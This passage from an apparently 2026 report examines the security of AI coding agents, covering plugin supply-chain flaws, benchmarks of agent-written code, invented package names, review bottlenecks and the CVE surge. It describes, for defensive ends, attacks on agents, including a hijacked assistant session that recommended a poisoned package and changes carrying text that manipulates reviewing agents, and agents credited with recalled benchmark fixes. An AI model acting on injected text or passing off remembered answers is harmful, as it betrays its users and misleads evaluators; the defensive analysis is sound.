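| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix when AIR published; GitHub pointed out that it blocks such branch names |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

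GitHub's reply is correct for plugins hosted on GitHub, but Sakis (2026) observes in *Plugin4Shell* that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, where the block doesn't apply. In late September, Digital Matters still found no mention of such a check in Copilot's changelog. Google moved ordinary consumers from Gemini CLI to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June, but anyone still using Gemini CLI has a tool with a published flaw and no patch.

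The fixes got little publicity. OpenAI's list of changes mentions the verification of plugin checkouts, but none of the nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 does. Digital Matters also found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the identifier that scanning tools use to match known flaws to installed software. A security team that relied on those tools could have kept an old version without any warning.

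Reports from September mention no known attacks. AIR, which sells a marketplace and a filter for agent plugins, claims that this was the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem. That seems too strong, since Invariant Labs had described changing tool descriptions 17 months earlier. The central finding doesn't depend on that claim, though, and it led two vendors to change their products.

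### Which checks carry over

Many ordinary package managers had already solved the problem that Plugin4Shell exposed. They keep a lockfile, which lists the hash of every package a project uses, and they refuse any download whose hash doesn't match. A Git commit hash also depends on the content, so the coding agents could have made the same check, though there is less to compare for other AI components.

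| Component | What the customer can verify | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Library | The hash of the package and the publisher's signature | The publisher's own version is malicious |
| Plugin or skill | That the installed files match the reviewed commit | The review missed something, or the plugin fetches more from a link |
| Open-weight model | The hash of the weights file | Training planted a trigger |
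| Outside tool server | The hash or signature of each description | The server's code and results change |
| Hosted model | Its answers to test questions | The supplier changes the model or the systems around it |

Pinning has to refer to content rather than a name. Red Hat gives the example of build steps that refer to an outside project's main branch and so run whatever that branch contains when the build runs. A hosted model's dated version name is more stable, but the customer still has to trust the supplier about what it refers to.

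A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Developers can sign plugins, tool descriptions and model weights much as they sign software packages. But a signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. In 2020, attackers tampered with the process that built SolarWinds' network-management software, and the company signed the result and distributed it to as many as 18,000 customers.

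Hashes have the same limitation. Trent describes an intrusion, reported by the security firm Mandiant in September 2026, in which an attacker hijacked a developer's session with a coding assistant. The assistant recommended a poisoned Python package that stole login tokens, and a worm then spread through about 100 of the victim company's repositories. A lockfile would have recorded the poisoned package's hash, and later installs would have accepted the same package. Coding agents choose suppliers whenever they recommend packages, and they sometimes recommend package names they have invented, so a team may want a list of approved packages as well as a record of their hashes.

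Withdrawing a plugin is also less effective than withdrawing a hosted service. After the security company Zenity reported a set of malicious skills, Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Copies already on developers' machines stayed there until somebody deleted them by hand. The shop could delete its copies quickly only if it had an up-to-date inventory of the plugins each of its agents had installed.

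## How secure the generated code is

A coding agent can write unsafe code without any attacker being involved, even if the shop using it checks every plugin it installs. The agent may have read only the shop's files and done exactly what the developer asked. The code may also pass all its tests, because functional tests rarely check for things users shouldn't be able to do.

### An order lookup that passes its test

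Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that shows customers their orders on the support desk. The agent writes this:

```python
def get_order(order_id, customer):
    return orders.find(order_id)
```

The functional test requests one of Alice's orders on her behalf:

```python
def test_customer_can_see_own_order():
    assert get_order(1001, customer=alice).item == "lamp"
```

The test passes, but the function never uses `customer`. If Alice asks for order 1002, which belongs to Bob, she gets Bob's name and address. The missing permission check doesn't interfere with anything Alice is supposed to do, so no test of normal use will reveal it. A safe version compares the order's owner with the customer:

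```python
def get_order(order_id, customer):
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != customer.id:
        raise OrderNotFound()
    return order
```

To catch the missing check, a test has to attempt what the shop forbids:

```python
def test_customer_cannot_see_another_order():
    with pytest.raises(OrderNotFound):
        get_order(1002, customer=alice)  # Bob's order
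```

This test passes only if the function raises the error. Order 1002 must exist in the test data, or a function that rejects only missing orders would also pass. The safe version gives the same error for a missing order and for somebody else's, so Alice can't use the error to find out which order numbers exist. `customer` must come from the login and never from an email or the model.

*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a flaw like this in the home-automation program Home Assistant, which served its error log through a route that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Other flaws are harder to spot. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) describes one in the compiler for the Vyper programming language. The compiler has to copy an array's data before it stores the array's new length. If it does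 these in the wrong order, every functional test still passes, but a program can write outside the array.

### The early studies

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, in situations where a mistake could create a known kind of security flaw. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of the completions were vulnerable. Because the researchers chose risky situations, this figure doesn't show how much of Copilot's code was unsafe overall. The completions were also short, averaging about 20 lines.

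In a Stanford study, Perry and colleagues (2022) found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that their code was secure. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) suggests that people review fluent code less carefully than their own rough drafts. The article also attributes a vulnerability rate of 40–45% to both this study and one that counted code completions, but Perry and colleagues compared groups of people, so a shared figure would mean little.

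Both studies used models that are now very old, but they remain useful as history because they identified two separate problems: flaws in the code and misplaced confidence in it.

### How SusVibes builds a task

Newer benchmarks test agents that write whole features. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and accepting the result with little review.

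Each task comes from a public Python project whose developers fixed a vulnerability. The researchers took the version just before the fix and had an agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. Another agent wrote a request for that feature, describing what it should do without mentioning security. The agent under test has to write the feature again. The reference solutions average 175 lines, and the projects average 236,000 lines of code.

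Two sets of tests grade the result. The functional tests come from the project as it was before the fix, and the security tests are those the developers added with the fix. The researchers kept a task only if three known versions behaved as expected:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original feature, with the flaw | Pass | Fail |
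| Feature after the developers' fix | Pass | Pass |

The middle row means that each task has the same trap as the order lookup, since at least one version works and is unsafe.

The functional score is the share of tasks in which the agent's code passes the functional tests, and the secure score is the share in which it passes both the functional and the security tests. Security tests alone would be a poor measure because code that does nothing is usually safe. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest functional score, 57.0%, but its secure score was 11.8%. About 21% of its working solutions were therefore secure (11.8 / 57.0).

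Some of the failures were subtle. In the web framework Django, a password check should take about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately for accounts without one, so an attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames exist.

The security tests check for a flaw that the project is known to have had, so code that passes may still contain a different one. They can also reject a safe solution that differs from the original fix. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all the security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended too closely on one implementation.

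### The latest scores

Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, tests new agents on an extended version of SusVibes. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. It tells agents to follow good security practice but not that a vulnerability is involved. Haynes calculated the first five figures in the table's last column, and the same division gives the figure for Fable 5.2.

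| Product and model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

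The Fable 5.2 scores are from November 2026, in Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. That post also lists Fable 5.1 at the same 36.9% SecPass, slightly below its September score. The September figures imply that 179 of the 200 tasks counted towards the score, so the drop since September is a single task.

Agents improved quickly before that. In June, the best secure score on the leaderboard was 24.0%, for Cursor with GPT-5.5. But even Fable 5.1 left the old flaw in 89 of its 156 working solutions. Haynes compares merging such code because it passes tests to flipping a coin. The comparison is fair for these tasks, which all involve code that once had a vulnerability. The risk should be much lower for ordinary changes, such as a new heading on the refund report.

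The security of generated code also depends on the software around the model. According to Endor Labs, Fable 5 had a secure score of 29% in Cursor, about ten percentage points higher than in Claude Code. Buyers should therefore look for a score for the combination of model and product they plan to use.

### Why remembered fixes don't count

The projects in SusVibes are public, so a model may have seen the fix for a task during training. Endor Labs gives no credit for a solution if the agent recalled the published fix or found it online, in the project's history or in leftover files. The benchmark also includes a few trap tasks whose security tests require details that nobody is likely to guess, so an agent that passes one has probably seen the answer. A language model makes the final decision on each suspicious solution, so some decisions may be wrong.

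Removing remembered fixes from the count changes the ranking. With them included, Opus 5 scored 92.2% functional and 46.4% secure, ahead of Fable 5.1's secure score of 41.3%. Without them, Opus 5 fell to 73.7% functional and 32.4% secure. By those figures, about three-quarters of the working solutions it lost were secure, compared with 44% of those it kept. Counting the remembered fixes would have overstated how secure the model's work is on unfamiliar code.

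A removed solution counts as a failure on both scores. Endor Labs removed 63 solutions for Fable 5.2 and 17 for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.2's lower functional score doesn't show that it writes working code less often. Its 57% also doesn't show that its working code is safer, because the two models' percentages cover quite different sets of tasks.

A model that has memorized published fixes for a famous library might help the developer who maintains it. The shop's order lookup is private code with no published fix to memorize, so the scores after removal are a better guide for the shop.

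In June, Compagna reported that a closer review had found other faults that had inflated some earlier scores: fixes left in the agents' workspace and errors in the security scoring. Endor Labs benefits commercially from low scores, but Zhao and colleagues had already found a wide gap between how often generated code works and how often it is secure.

### Which flaws agents leave in

Wu and colleagues, several of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found a similar gap in October 2026 with their own benchmark, LSCBench. It turns each of 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The requests never mention security, and the hidden security tests attack the running program. Six leading models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best secure score, 25.1%.

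A third study, by Ilya Kabanov, gave four models 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that 83% to 95% of the answers worked and 24% to 36% were also free of the flaw each task tested for. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but says it had no influence on the design or conclusions.

The LSCBench results differed greatly by type of flaw. These are the shares of attempts, across all six models, that were both functional and secure:

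| Type of flaw | Functional and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as writing outside an array | 34.3% |
| Unsafe handling of paths and files | 24.3% |
| Injection, such as text that runs as a command | 23.9% |
| Missing or wrong access control | 18.3% |
| Server fetches an address the attacker chose | 2.4% |
| Exposure of information | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues point out that a programmer can often prevent a memory error with a check beside the risky line, and careful programmers include such checks anyway. The rules at the bottom of the table depend instead on how people will use the program. A request for an order lookup doesn't include the rule that Alice must not see Bob's order, or that a reply must leave out the card number. A person at the shop would know both rules, but the agent has to infer them.

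An agent may overlook the same problems in its tests as in its code. In one task, Kimi-K3 wrote a tool for importing archives, along with 33 checks. The tool passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a function that lets a file create arbitrary objects in the program. Two other models used the safe version of that function. Taking more steps didn't reliably help either. Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the best secure score.

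Flaws in a project's existing code can also lead an agent to repeat them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. In one experiment, agents filled in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. A similar function in the project might check an array's bounds in the safe version but not in the unsafe one. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower with the unsafe version.

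The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web application beside unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours, while secure ones raised it. The C and C++ experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks, all at sites of known memory flaws, so its larger effect may not apply to most work. Still, if the shop's old invoice lookup doesn't check who owns an invoice, an agent may copy that omission into the new order lookup, so fixing the old function also removes a bad example.

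### What reduces the number of flaws

The easiest measure is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with one added sentence asking for an implementation without plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's secure score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max's from 22.0% to 37.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, from 18.0% to 19.1%. Functional scores changed by at most about three points. The added sentence barely improved results on the two types of flaw at the bottom of the table.

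Zhao and colleagues earlier found smaller gains with Claude 4 Sonnet. When they told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, its secure score rose from 11.8% to 15.1% and its functional score fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to work out the likely flaws, its secure score was 14.5% and its functional score was 50.0%. These results are compatible with the later ones, because the model was older and the starting prompt already included a general security reminder.

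A developer can be more specific than either reminder by stating the rule, such as "Customers may see only their own orders." Agents most often lack this kind of information, so supplying it should help more than a general request for security. Neither team tested this, but Yang and colleagues found that stating the limits of a task made permission checks on coding agents much more accurate.

A second review pass looks promising but is harder to assess. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. All of that code was known to be vulnerable, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms on safe code, nor does it measure whether agents can fix the flaws they find. But it suggests that agents often write flaws they can recognise.

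Using a different model for the review may catch more flaws. In LSCBench, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution for 198 of the 450 tasks (44%), compared with 113 for the best single model. A team choosing among the six solutions for each task would reach 198 only if it could always identify a secure one when there was one.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which a testing agent writes a functional test and a security test before another agent writes the code. The testing agent has no access to the code, so it can't adjust its tests to match. To test the security of the order lookup, it would still need the rule that one customer may not read another's orders.

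There is less evidence on static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. The mitigation experiments by Wu and by Zhao tested only changes to the prompt, so they don't show how many flaws a scanner would have caught. A scanner can detect a database command built by joining strings, because that pattern is dangerous in almost any program. It can't determine from `get_order` alone that orders are private, so somebody would have to give it a rule. Scanners also raise false alarms, as Cui's scan of public agent projects did. A scanner is still worth running for the patterns it can detect, but the shop shouldn't expect it to replace the test with Bob's order.

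### Package names that don't exist

Generated code can also be unsafe because of the packages it depends on. An attacker who notices that models repeatedly generate the same nonexistent package name can publish malware under that name, a practice known as slopsquatting. The package manager then installs the malware because the code lists it as a dependency. The trust boundary fails because the developer treats a model's suggestion as evidence that a package is genuine, even though the main public registries let anyone with an email address publish one.

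*PackMonitor* (2026) cites a study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024 in which 19.7% of recommended packages did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models from late 2025 and early 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to nonexistent packages, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such mention. The open-weight model tested, DeepSeek V3.2, was not much worse than the others, unlike the open models in the earlier study.

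Small models that run on a developer's own computer may do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 21.7% of the package names that local coding models produced. About half of the flagged names, or roughly 11% of the total, did not exist. The rest existed but looked suspicious, such as "pil" (the well-known project is called Pillow).

Of the 2,282 invented package names that Churilov tracked, 25 (about 1%) appeared in a registry within six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who could register one might reach users of several companies' products.

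Churilov tested models that answered from memory. An agent that can search a registry should invent fewer names, but finding a package there doesn't prove it is safe, because an attacker may have already registered the name. The search catches only unregistered names, which would only have caused a failed installation. An approved list of packages would block the attacker's package, provided that a person reviews each addition.

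### Is human-written code any safer?

SusVibes can't show whether models write safer code than people. The researchers chose only features that human developers had first written with a vulnerability, so those first attempts would have a secure score of 0% by construction, and Fable 5.1's 37.4% doesn't show that it writes safer code. A benchmark made only of features that a certain model had got wrong would favor people in the same way. LSCBench has the same limitation, since its tasks also come from vulnerabilities in existing software.

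Functional tests can miss vulnerabilities in human-written code too. Each vulnerable human version had passed the project's functional tests, and developers had accepted it into a real project.

The study by Perry and colleagues had a proper comparison group, but it compared people who had a 2022 assistant with people who had none, so it doesn't show how an agent working alone compares with a developer today. Counting the flaws in human and generated code from real projects wouldn't settle the question either, because teams may give agents easier work, or review their changes more or less closely as the volume grows.

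None of these studies fairly compares current agents with professional developers. A fair study would give both the same feature requests, chosen without regard to who had failed at them before, and grade the results with the same hidden tests. The developers would need normal working conditions, including time to read an unfamiliar project, which would make the study expensive. Its results would also go out of date quickly, because the best secure score on Endor Labs' leaderboard rose from 24.0% to 37.4% between June and September 2026.

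## Reviewing and repairing more code than people can read

A colleague normally has to approve an agent's change before it enters the released code. Review is a trust boundary because authors can't approve their own changes. The reviewer reads the code, asks about anything unclear, and accepts it under their own name.

Before coding agents, both the person who wrote a change and the person who approved it had usually understood it by the time it was released. A reviewer at the shop would have known that Alice must not see Bob's order, even if the request for the order lookup didn't mention it. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to understand the code, and may have nobody to ask why it works the way it does. The boundary's effectiveness then depends on how much time that one person has to read the code.

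### When arrivals double

Suppose four of the shop's developers each spend ten hours a week on reviews, and each change takes 30 minutes to review. Together they can review 80 changes a week, which is also how many arrive. Then coding agents double the number of changes arriving. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Before | Same care | Same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes arriving each week | 80 | 160 | 160 |
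| Minutes per review | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Changes reviewed each week | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Changes waiting after ten weeks | 0 | 800 | 0 |

If the reviewers keep taking 30 minutes per change, the queue grows by 80 changes a week, and after ten weeks a new change has to wait ten more weeks for review. If they work fast enough to keep up, each change gets only 15 minutes. The shop could also add reviewers, limit how many changes its agents submit, or release some changes that no person has read.

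### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
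| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. If the shares in the table apply to the same period as the total, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

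Careful review didn't get faster either. In 2026, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues estimate that adopting and using the tools raised a developer's output about 1.5 times, and that the rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

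The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they reversed an earlier change, did not rise. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in everyday quality, because someone will probably complain within hours if a change breaks the checkout page. But it is weak evidence that the code is secure. The unsafe order lookup works for every honest customer, so nobody has a reason to undo it. If a researcher reports the flaw a year later, the shop will probably add the missing check and keep the lookup, so the revert count won't change.

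He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same author within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change and found no clear excess. Two weeks is a short time in which to discover a security flaw, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents.

### More code than releases

Most of the extra code doesn't turn into extra releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

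They attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as reviewing and launching software. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and, for illustration, equal weights on the two inputs, doubling the code while human effort stays fixed raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

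The study doesn't isolate review from other bottlenecks, such as deciding what to build. Some of the extra code may also be of little value. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps did not. A bottleneck can help security, because code that never ships can't harm customers. But the company that He and colleagues studied eased its bottleneck partly by letting more changes through without a human reading them.

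### What happens to the reader's attention

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) maps how people who write and review software think AI affects review. The researchers collected blog posts and Reddit threads by these practitioners, used a language model to label a random sample of 3,100 documents from 2025 and 2026, and based the map on those labels.

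According to these practitioners, a heavier review load tires reviewers and makes them skim. Polished code makes them less careful, because a subtle mistake looks like the work of a competent colleague. They also have to work out what the code is for, since no human author decided its purpose. Reviewers who skim learn less about the product, which makes their next reviews worse. The sources include software vendors and people with strong opinions, so the map is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating how common these problems are.

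Studies have produced conflicting results on how much agent-written code people review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a public dataset received no review. In the GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the share of merged agent-written changes without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the median review rate across 224 organisations was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for both.

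Part of the conflict is about who counts as a second person. Agarwal and colleagues report that the developer who started the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agent-written changes, while only 21.5% of human-written changes lacked an independent reviewer. If that developer counts as the author, the agent-written change has crossed the trust boundary with only one person's approval. I think the developer should count as the author when they have a deadline to meet, though they may still catch many problems.

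### What scanners recognise

A scanner can process 160 changes a week without becoming less thorough. It can search for the fixed pattern of an unprotected database command, but a missing permission check has no such pattern.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a program can enforce ownership: it may compare the owner with the caller, search only the caller's records, call a permission function, or rely on a check in another file. A scanner would have to recognise all of these in every framework. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), pattern rules can't detect errors in business logic either.

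Yang, Kang and colleagues tested several tools on 69 pairs of real web functions. Each pair contains the code from before and after its developers fixed an access-control flaw. A useful tool should flag the old version and accept the new one. The percentages are averages over 35 projects.

| Tool | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (scanner) | 0% | 0% |
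| Semgrep (scanner) | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| A model shown only the relevant code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| FLINT (the researchers' own tool) | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% |

CodeQL had no rule for this kind of flaw in the languages tested. Semgrep's warnings were nearly worthless because it flagged the fixed code almost as often as the vulnerable code. The other four tools all used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The two coding agents probably did better than the model alone because they could explore the whole project.

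The coding agents' task was easier than an ordinary reviewer's because the researchers pointed them to one function and asked specifically about access control. The agents were less precise on 41 functions with previously unreported flaws. Claude Code flagged 34 of these functions but correctly located the flaw in only 21, while Codex flagged 40 and correctly located the flaw in 23. FLINT flagged 33 and correctly located the flaw in 28, though its designers had chosen the flaws from their own discoveries.

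One of those flaws was a permission check that looked valid but approved everyone. Before deleting an access token, a business-intelligence product checked whether the caller had permission, but the code used the caller's own user ID as the token's owner instead of looking up the real one. When the researchers gave a model this code, it reported no flaw. FLINT therefore lets a model suggest checks but accepts one only if ordinary code can trace the values and confirm that the check restricts this caller's access to this record.

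Scanners have the advantage of giving the same results each time. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five versions of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the results with those of Snyk's own scanner. Of the 161 distinct findings that only the models reported, 80 appeared in just one of five identical runs. When a model found something that the scanner also reported, it usually found it in all five runs.

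The models and the scanner also made different mistakes. In one project, every model run reported a database injection in code that only printed the command. In another, every run reported what was probably a real injection that the scanner had missed. But the models often found one example of a repeated flaw and overlooked the rest, which the scanner listed systematically. Snyk sells the scanner and used its findings as the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with the scanner better than it measures accuracy.

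### How many bugs model reviewers catch

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues measured how well agents review whole changes. They used 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed, and reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging. The agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug.

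The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, from February. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs. The Opus 5 agent caught 79.6% of those and 64.2% of the half they had missed, so the people and the agent together would have caught 82.1%.

The human rate of 50% comes from how the researchers built the test, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 reviews better than people. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found and doesn't penalise false alarms, and most of its bugs are probably unrelated to security. Still, an agent that finds nearly two-thirds of the bugs that got past reviewers is worth having. At the study's average of $2.97 per review, reviewing all 160 of the shop's weekly changes would cost about $475.

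The agents did worse on larger changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. On 800 more tasks from a large company's private code, their performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The missing check in the order lookup is similar, because a reviewer has to know the shop's rule to notice it. Agents also sometimes accepted a misleading description of the change.

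People may not benefit much from reading an agent's comments. The researchers cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received a model's review found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

### Do the writer and reviewer share blind spots?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, with several independent agents required to agree before a change is accepted. It concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to write. It also warns that a submitted change can contain text that manipulates the reviewing agent. A model that reviews strangers' code is therefore open to prompt injection and needs the same limits as any other agent.

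*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gathers evidence that models tend to make similar mistakes. In one study it cites, tests written by models had the same blind spots as the models themselves, while people's errors were more varied. None of the papers it surveys directly tested using a model to review code written by a model.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, later ran such a test on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the draft but could not run it, then submitted a final version. The table gives the share of problems solved.

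| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three and broke three others. That fits the worry that a model will miss its own mistakes, but GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably. Using a different model as the reviewer could also do harm, since GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's solutions and broke 13. On these problems, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence. A reviewer that only comments would do less damage than one that rewrites the code.

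In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 texts written by Claude, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have done better only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Song had to exclude some records of uncertain origin, and only a third of the material was code.

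A second model is worth trying, but it can't supply a rule that neither model has, such as "orders are private". The test with Bob's order would help more than a third reviewer.

People can then read the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. At the shop, these would include anything that affects logins, refunds, access to customer records or the build pipeline. Automated review and tests could handle a new heading on the refund report. The practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied expect such a policy to reduce delays, whereas requiring human approval for every change would add to them. Somebody still has to sort the changes correctly, and an agent shouldn't be able to label its own change as routine.

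### The repair backlog

The same tools can cheaply find flaws in code that has been in use for years. FLINT found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in 44 of 57 popular applications, for an average of less than one US cent per function examined. The maintainers then have to reproduce each flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing, and get users to install it.

They also have to reject false reports. On five complete applications, FLINT raised a definite finding for 49% of the 786 functions that handle requests. Its designers read the 24 findings that the tool ranked highest. Eight were real or plausible, seven had little impact, and nine were not flaws.

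KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026. By another count, there were 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the total.

Maintainers may take a while even to confirm a flaw. FLINT's designers reported all 112 flaws to the developers, but of the six applications in their published selection, only Mattermost's developers had confirmed the report they received by publication. The designers had searched the code in October and November 2026, so the other developers had not had long to respond.

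Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that researchers find. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, and *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar figure for flaws found by AI. The backlog is therefore less alarming than its size suggests, but if the share stays steady, the number of exploited flaws will grow with the total. At 1.4%, that number is about 670 for flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 for those recorded in 2026 so far. Attackers may also exploit more of the recent flaws later.

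Other counts agree that exploitation is growing but disagree on how fast. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% while published flaws rose 105%. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google found the number of exploitations grew by almost 100%. The difference may come from what each organisation counts as exploitation.

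Working through the list in order of severity would be a poor use of the shop's time. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends also considering whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and what a breach would cost. A moderate flaw in the public order page may deserve attention before a critical one in a program that runs on an isolated computer. The list also leaves out flaws that exist only in the shop's own code, such as the one in the order lookup, so the shop has to look for those itself.

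Agents can write many of the fixes, but each fix is another change that somebody has to review. Ma, Rong and colleagues found that automated patches often leave the flaw open or break the feature. Fixes are also harder for agents to review. In the study of 1,000 pull requests, an agent's odds of catching a bug were about half as high when the change was itself a bug fix, after adjusting for size and other factors. The researchers suspect that agents focus on whether the fix works and pay less attention to whether it breaks anything else.

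Hinton reports that Cisco's Talos researchers expect the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. That seems plausible for software that rarely changes, but it is less likely for companies like the one He and colleagues studied, which was producing three times as many changes as a year earlier.

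## Recording what was generated and who answers for it

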